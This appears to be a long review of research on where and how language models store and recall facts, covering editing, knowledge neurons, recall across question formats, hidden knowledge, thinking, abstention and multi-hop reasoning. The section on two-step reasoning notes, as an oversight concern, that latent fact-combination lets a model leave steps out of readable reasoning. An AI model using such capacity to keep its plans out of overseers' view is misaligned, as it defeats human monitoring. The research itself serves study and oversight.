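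To see what the subject's vector contains by then, they converted it into word probabilities, as if it were the top layer's vector. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's most probable words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark", none of which were in the prompt. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. These words came mainly from early feed-forward layers. The model apparently retrieves many facts about a subject before selecting the one that completes the sentence, which would explain why tracing points to the entity.

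The last step picks "Apple" out of this mixture. Attention consists of many heads, each with its own weights, and in about 70% of the predictions a head in the upper layers picked out the answer. Some of these heads had links between subjects and answers in their weights. Attention may therefore store facts as well as move them around, which agrees with the finding that models without feed-forward layers can still memorise biographies.

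The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last token of the subject than feed-forward layers do. The account based on GPT-2 and GPT-J may describe one family of models better than transformers in general.

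### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

The argument that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers relies heavily on editing. Tracing locates facts in those layers, and rewriting the weights there changes the facts. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts, and the averages could agree even if the individual cases did not. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the two results agree for individual facts.

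Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect at each layer and how well ROME changed each fact at several layers. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing found that fact. At layer 6, the usual place for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made, but edits in those layers still succeeded.

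The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason must be that ROME succeeded almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

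The three-memory example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone leaves the "capital of France" memory alone and adds a memory to a later layer that gives "Tokyo" ten points whenever the text asks for the capital of France. The model now answers "Tokyo", by 10 points to 5, even though the edit was not made where the fact is stored and the old fact is still there. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

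This result weakens the inference from editing more than it weakens tracing. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact, and that it revealed the importance of the subject's last token. They see tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions. Their result agrees with one part of the original proposal, Meng and colleagues' guess that the particular middle layer would not matter, but it doesn't support the claim that a successful edit at a layer confirms that the fact was there.

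Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the same point more strongly with a broader behaviour, answering truthfully. An earlier study had used classifiers to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion weights, and had made its answers more truthful by shifting the output of those heads. The same shift at 16 random heads did much less, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best edit at each set of heads, and found that random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. Both came close to the result of training all of the heads' output weights. Editing a single head did as well for five of the 24 heads they tried at random. Truthfulness is not a single fact, so the result may not carry over directly to editing facts, but it shows that a narrow edit can work at places chosen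 at random.

Researchers can also choose where to store facts. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, trained a small set of add-on weights for each of 150 films and left the main model unchanged. In a test on 30 films, the model's score on questions about a film rose from 1.7% to 30.0% with that film's add-on and did not change with another film's. The learned facts must be in the add-ons, because training could change nothing else. Pretraining, by contrast, can spread a fact over any weights that help to predict it.

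### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the parts that these methods find hold knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar in BERT, using sentence pairs from BLiMP. The method repeatedly found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts were, and in the same layers.

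Niu and colleagues saw two problems with taking this as evidence that BERT handles grammar and facts by the same mechanism. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to occur with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together more than any rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons also changed few decisions. The largest drop in BERT's accuracy on a set of pairs was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which changing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

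Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL continued "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. ROME changed the edited sentence in over 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in Llama 2, but succeeded much less often on reversed statements and synonyms in both models. (Edited models also often fail on two-step questions that depend on the edited fact.) Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", meaning patterns in the words the model produces, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

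Given the reversal curse, the reversed test is weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit that changes only one direction may be changing everything that was stored in that entry. BERT often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same LAMA question, so the synonym failures are also a fault that edits share with the facts they replace. Whether the result counts as knowledge depends on the standard. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, the edited model has encoded that the capital of Canada is Rome but does not know it.

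Niu and colleagues have a stronger case against the two-stage picture of recall. When they repeated causal tracing on grammatical sentences, they no longer saw a separation between feed-forward recall at the subject and attention at the end, and many individual facts didn't show it either. They agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, but reject their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues think the problem is editing only feed-forward weights, and that researchers should study attention and the layers together. The work on recall in steps, which also found facts in attention heads, supports this view.

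### One fact, several question formats

If a model had a single entry for each fact, the entry would serve every kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this in June 2026 with 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations such as capitals and the instruments that musicians play. They put each fact in six formats:

- continuing a plain sentence
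- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right answer out of four
- choosing the wrong answer out of two
- judging whether a statement is true

They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints. A fact counted as learned in a format once the model gave the right answer a high enough probability, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for guessing. A format counted as learned once at least a quarter of the facts had reached that level in it. If all the formats draw on one store, then

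$$E(f,t)\le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\,E(t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the checkpoint at which the model learns fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest checkpoint at which it learns $f$ in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the checkpoint at which it learns format $t$ itself. OLMo learned to fill in blanks after about 70,000 updates and to answer multiple-choice questions after about 99,000. If OLMo keeps facts in a single store and could fill in "The capital city of France is ___" at 70,000 updates, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by 99,000.

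Of the 1,380 fact-format pairs, 1,031 were suitable for testing the prediction, which failed for 47.9% of them. For the version with 32 billion weights, it failed for 50.3%. Facts that the model first learned to produce, by continuing a sentence or answering an open question, usually became available in other formats too. Facts that it first learned to pick from a list often did not become available in other formats, probably because picking requires less knowledge.

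The failure rate probably overstates the separation between formats. A format can count as learned while the model still fails on three-quarters of the facts in it, yet the prediction is that the model will then recall in that format every fact it has learned in another. The model may have recalled some facts late only because it was still getting used to the format. But even after training, which facts the model recalled best depended on the format. The combination of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation in the probability of the right answer, compared with 3% for format alone, 35% for the fact alone and 39% for differences in wording.

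This could still happen with a single store that is easier to access with some questions than others. Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked for the components involved in four finished models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each fact and format, they trained a procedure to find a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing the set had to disrupt the answer in that format without affecting other formats or other facts. When the prompt hid the subject, for example by replacing "France" with "xx", restoring the set's normal activations had to restore the answer.

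They found such sets for all the models. In a representative case, which tested OLMo-2-7B on the official languages of countries, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the sets recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. They measured these effects on wordings not used in the search.

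This is the best evidence so far that how a model produces a fact depends on the question, but it is weaker evidence about storage. The procedure searched for separable sets, so its success shows that they exist, but other sets may work equally well. Elhelo and colleagues did not count how many sets encode a fact. A neuron's activation also depends on the layers below it, so a set could be passing on a fact retrieved elsewhere. And because the search used only facts that the models answered well in every format, it provides little evidence about obscure ones.

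The same sets help explain why thinking improves recall. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own set lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% if it wrote out intermediate steps first. Elhelo and colleagues then removed, for each fact, the most damaging set from another format. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% for answers after thinking. When it thinks, the model therefore seems to recall the fact partly through parts it normally uses for other kinds of question. Some of the larger loss could also occur because a longer answer gives the damage more chances to cause an error.

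### What "stored in the weights" can mean

No experiment has found a place in a language model where a fact can be read, changed or deleted like a row in a database, with every query reflecting the change. The closest equivalent is a set of weights whose removal makes the model fail to answer a question about the fact. Which weights these are depends on the question, the model, and how well the remaining weights can make up for their loss.

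Knowledge can still be in the weights without being stored in one place. Given the same prompt, GPT-2 XL places the Space Needle in Seattle before an edit to its weights and in Paris afterwards, so the answer must come from the weights, but it draws on many of them. Hundreds of memories contribute to a layer's output, several layers add facts about the subject, and attention heads select among those facts. Storage is also redundant. The model keeps most of its confidence in an answer when the few most important neurons are turned off, and it can often reach the answer another way when it writes out its reasoning.

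Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit or deletion that targets one format may leave the fact intact in others, or recoverable through thinking. To confirm that dangerous or private information is gone, someone would have to test the model in many formats, in both directions, and with thinking switched on.

It also affects how many facts a model can hold. If models store a fact separately for each direction, and partly separately for each kind of question, then a fact they can use in all these cases takes more than about 10 bits. The estimate of 200 million facts per billion weights would then be too high for such facts, though nobody has measured by how much.

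## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall the fact from that question. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated the second kind of failure with models that could recite invented biographies but still failed questions about them. To find out how common this is with real facts, Calderon and colleagues at Google Research tested each fact in several ways.

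### Ten questions about one fact

Their test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. An automated pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts, wrote ten questions about each, and used web search to discard questions with more than one right answer. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson:

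| Question | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct (two wordings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse (two wordings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
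| Multiple choice (four) | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

The first two questions test encoding. They recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the pretraining data, so a model that stores the fact at all in its weights should answer them correctly. The direct and reverse questions test recall.

Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight responses each time. Another model marked each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, where "other" includes refusals. The score for a question $q$ is

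$$g(q)=\frac{c}{c+i}$$

where $c$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. With three correct, one incorrect and four in the remaining categories, the score is 0.75. A fact $f$ is encoded if at least one of its two encoding questions $E_f$ scores above 0.5 without thinking. It is known if all four of its direct and reverse questions $Q_f$ do:

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q\in E_f} g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q\in Q_f} g(q)>0.5$$

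Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gets 0.9 on the completion about Paterson, 0.8 and 0.6 on the direct questions, and 0.3 and 0.4 on the reverse ones. It has encoded the fact but doesn't know it. If thinking lifts the reverse scores to 0.8 and 0.6 and leaves the direct ones alone, the fact falls into the category "recall with thinking". If the reverse scores stay below 0.5, it counts as a recall failure. These are two of five profiles, and the table shows what percentage of the facts fell into each for three models:

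| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |

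GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 34% and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

Making a model larger helped mainly with encoding. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight one, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model had stored but couldn't produce many facts that the smaller one had never stored.

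### Rare facts and reverse questions

To see which facts are hard to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of their facts that came from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth that came from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap was 5 points for encoding and about 21 for recall, and several other strong models had recall gaps above 25 points. Thinking helped more with rare facts, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap to 12.5 points.

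Researchers had usually blamed such errors on storage. When Mallen and colleagues, who built a test called PopQA, and Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models struggle with facts about obscure subjects, the common explanation was that the models lacked the capacity to memorise them. That explanation could be right for smaller models, and failed recall could be the better explanation for larger ones, since the smaller Gemma models had much larger encoding gaps between popular and rare facts than the frontier models did.

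Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give some independent support for the idea that large models store rarer facts well. They put a false capital in the prompt and checked whether the model still gave the true one. Seventeen of 31 models gave the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, but frequency made no difference in the two largest Qwen3 models. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare items firmly, or that their measure of frequency may not have matched Qwen3's training text. The test also covers only countries, none of which is as rare as, say, the bassist of a 1980s Glasgow band.

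Among encoded facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions correctly, in line with the reversal curse. But when the models had to pick the answer from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

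That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question includes the missing name, "Love and Money", among its options. A model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the order it learned, and check whether the bassist is Paterson, so it doesn't need a stored link from Paterson to the band. Picking can also be easier because some wrong options are easy to eliminate. In this case, the question itself rules out one of them, Friends Again.

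Wording mattered less than earlier work suggests. None of 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more conversational versions showed a significant difference. But these tests compared overall success rates, which could be the same even if a model answered different facts correctly under each wording, as BERT often did with paraphrases.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

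WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model answers at least one of two questions correctly, and as known if it answers four out of four correctly. This difference in thresholds would by itself produce a gap between the two rates. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others and with or without a lead-in text, $1-0.1^2=99\%$ of the facts would count as encoded and only $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ as known, close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%.

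The same arithmetic can produce most of the popularity gap. If the chance of passing each question is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, the model encodes 99.8% and 98.8% of them, respectively, but knows 85% and 63%. A seven-point difference per question becomes a difference of about 22 points in knowledge. This exaggerates the effect, because questions about the same fact are surely not independent, but the size of the recall gap still depends partly on how strict the definition is.

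Two other results don't depend on this counting rule. Thinking turned fewer than 20% of the non-encoded facts into known ones, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded ones, so the encoding test does identify facts that a model is more likely to recall when it thinks. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, even though those questions have the same answer as the encoding test.

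The lead-in text might also help a model guess. Its median length is 100 words, and it may contain clues that the bare question lacks, such as a person's profession, home town and dates. The pipeline discarded facts that looked easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so the texts don't simply give the answers away. But larger models are better at guessing. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training ended would control for this, because every correct completion would have to be a guess or an inference.

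The choice of facts matters more. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Wikipedia is probably the best-covered source in any training text, and other websites repeat much of it. The figure of 95% to 98% therefore applies to facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and is weak evidence about facts that appear on only one obscure web page. The experiments on invented facts suggest that those may well be missing from the weights.

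### Knowledge that shows only in activations

WikiProfile finds stored facts by changing the context, whereas *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's activations. *Inside-Out* defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations after a question and a candidate answer. If the classifier ranks answers better than any score based on word probabilities, Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge.

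They show how this works for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
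| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The model's own probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, and the classifier ranks all eight correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The classifier beat the best score based on word probabilities by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions (7.2% under stricter conditions), the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries.

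Like any probing classifier, this one may have learned part of the task itself. It was trained on other questions about the same four relations, so it could have picked up what a plausible record label looks like. A classifier that ranked answers at random would also sometimes put the right one first, especially if the model had produced only a few distinct wrong answers. However, asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct, which needs no classifier, also ranked answers better than the probability of producing them did. This agrees with the multiple-choice results in showing that recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

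Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge would come out in the right context. While it stays hidden, the three models answer fewer questions correctly than they could. They answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they always chose the most probable next word. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. The classifier would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

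### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps a model answer questions with several steps, and it also improves recall of facts that require no reasoning, such as who played bass in a band.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck, it might let the model infer the fact from others, or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored. Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently, which more variety can't explain. The results can't rule out inference, but thinking helped more with encoded facts, which points to recall. Gemma 3, which wasn't trained to think and was only instructed to write out its steps, became less consistent, so variety may be the better explanation for that model.

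Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. First they deleted the content of the model's thinking. They replaced it with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. The figures are percentages of correct answers on a single try:

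| Before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Filler gave most of the benefit on a single try. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each word, so even meaningless extra words give it more computation before it answers. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

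Over many tries, meaningless filler text did clearly worse than real thinking. To test whether the content of the thinking also matters, Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the facts that came up during thinking and remove any statement that gave the answer to the question. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini with thinking switched off. This worked much better than filler of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking but the right one after reading a list of the first nine.

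The paper calls this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people. The king example is slightly odd because the question requires counting as well as recall. The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so in some cases the model may have used the list like the options in a multiple-choice question.

Priming also lets errors in the thinking spread to the answer. Gemini answered 41.4% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly when all the facts in its thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause errors in both the thinking and the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question, and the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, although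 this requires a way to check the facts.

Reasoning models may not yet think in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling these models to think step by step improved their recall, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions also improved their recall.

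### Why models guess

Models seldom decline to answer when they can't recall a fact. On WikiProfile, partly correct answers and refusals together made up less than 5% of responses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this habit to both stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to write text that resembles its training text, and a plausible birthday resembles it whether or not it is correct. They prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model's statements are wrong:

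$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{misjudgement rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The misjudgement rate is how often the same model would misclassify statements as true or false if half were true and half were false. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess whether a stated birthday is correct for someone who never appeared in the text. The misjudgement rate for these people is close to a half, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound on the error rate is close to 1.

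The share of items seen exactly once is a standard statistical estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument applies to facts that are missing from the weights or barely present in them, and doesn't explain errors about facts that a model has stored.

The second part of the argument covers both kinds. Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score, so developers who optimise for these scores will produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave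 only partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p>t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure expects $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ and does better to decline. This works only if the model can estimate its own chances. The results on hidden knowledge suggest that there is usable information in its activations, but the model may not act on it.

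Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where this goes wrong in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most probable word that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know", and the most probable other word. For 27% of unanswerable questions, the non-refusal word scored higher. Parts of the model that push towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that push towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did alone. However, most of these questions were unanswerable because of a missing document or an unsuitable passage, so the same parts may not be involved when a model can't recall a fact.

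*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training also cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The highlighted results are from mathematics problems, where a model fails for reasons other than forgetting a fact.

### Factual recall in late 2026

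The newest models recall far more than those Calderon and colleagues tested. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals don't change it, which is close to the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 50%.

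In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. On its later leaderboard, which still used the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The current version drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

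If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers another 9%. So when it doesn't give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 models give a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate on the leaderboard. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion weights, has the next lowest rate, 8%.

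These scores can't show whether the gains since 2025 came from storing more facts or from recalling stored ones better. Each model gets one total, which doesn't separate errors on facts the model never stored from errors on facts it stored but failed to recall.

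## Combining two stored facts without written steps

Some questions require a model to recall one stored fact and use it to recall another. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call 86 the bridge entity because it links the two facts. The number isn't in the question, so a model that answers "radon" straight away has to find it and use it within its activations. A model that can recall each fact separately may still get the combined question wrong.

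An agent needs this ability whenever it acts without writing out its reasoning. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting in Lisbon for 25 April. To notice the conflict, the agent has to recall that Lisbon is in Portugal and that 25 April is a public holiday there. If its next output is the booking command, it has to connect these facts before it writes the date. Agents that think first write down some of these steps, but not all of them.

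*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) points out that whether models can combine facts without written steps also matters for oversight. If models could combine facts only in writing, people could follow an agent's plans by reading its reasoning, but the more a model can combine without writing, the more it can leave out of that reasoning.

### Knowing both facts and combining them

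Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, measured how often models know two facts and fail to combine them:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{questions with both facts known but the combined answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both facts known}}$$

Suppose a model knows both facts for 80 out of 100 questions and gets the combined answer right for 48 of those 80. Its gap is the share of the 80 it gets wrong, which is 32/80, or 40%. Press and colleagues found a large gap in several models, including GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion weights. Larger models knew more facts but were not much better at combining the ones they knew.

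Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately. They first checked whether describing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, indirectly made it more prominent in the model's activations. They then checked whether making it more prominent brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the question names the bridge entity. Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it.

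A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. A follow-up by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, includes the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But a model may answer correctly because many training texts mention both Johansson and the United States, or because the United States is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On the remaining questions, the best models combined about 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

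Questions like the one about Tesla avoid most of this problem, since few texts can mention both Tesla and radon in a way that gives the answer away. Balesni and colleagues also cite a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both shortcuts and real two-step recall.

### Combining invented facts

Invented facts rule out shortcuts, because no text from pretraining can link them. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They taught these facts to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of texts). For 450 couples, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), to show the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included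 only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. On combined questions about the 243 couples, they did well when they wrote out the steps but no better than chance when they answered immediately. The paper's first version, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), named this failure.

The later version reports that Llama 3 8B did better than chance when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only one of them was invented. In the second case, Balesni and colleagues taught the model, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator, whom the model knew from pretraining. The model recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the facts from pretraining about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions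 that required both, or roughly a third of those for which it could recall both facts. That is poor, but it can't come from a shortcut, because nothing in pretraining connected the invented person to Scala's creator.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why models can combine two facts if one is natural but not if neither is. A difference between facts learned in fine-tuning and those learned in pretraining is one possible explanation, but combining one of each should then fail too.

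Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same failure in small models that learned all their facts in pretraining. They reused the recipe of 100,000 invented biographies and gave each person a friend and an enemy. The models answered about 97% of single questions correctly, but only about 1% of combined questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, and tested the models on members of this group who were left out of the later question training. Accuracy on combined questions rose to 54% with sentences that didn't name the friend, and to 76% with a mixture of sentences and triples, only some of which named the friend. It was about 2% when the added text always named the friend. For people outside the group, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%,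 whatever the format of the added text.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra sentences taught associations specific to those people, not a general way to combine facts. But their models are small, with under a billion weights, and their text is artificial. They leave open whether real documents, which often mention several related facts together, teach the same kind of association about real people.

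### Results from 2026

Large models had become noticeably better by 2026, at least on facts from pretraining. In a test published in January, models had to answer questions like the one about Tesla immediately. The questions chained together atomic numbers, ages at death, prize winners, American states and similar facts, with enough possible answers that always giving the commonest one would score under 5%. The percentages of correct answers were:

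| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, written after the question, and it helped here as it does with single facts. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones correctly. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because it has no setting that turns thinking off. The test used a workaround to suppress it, but some thinking may have gone undetected.

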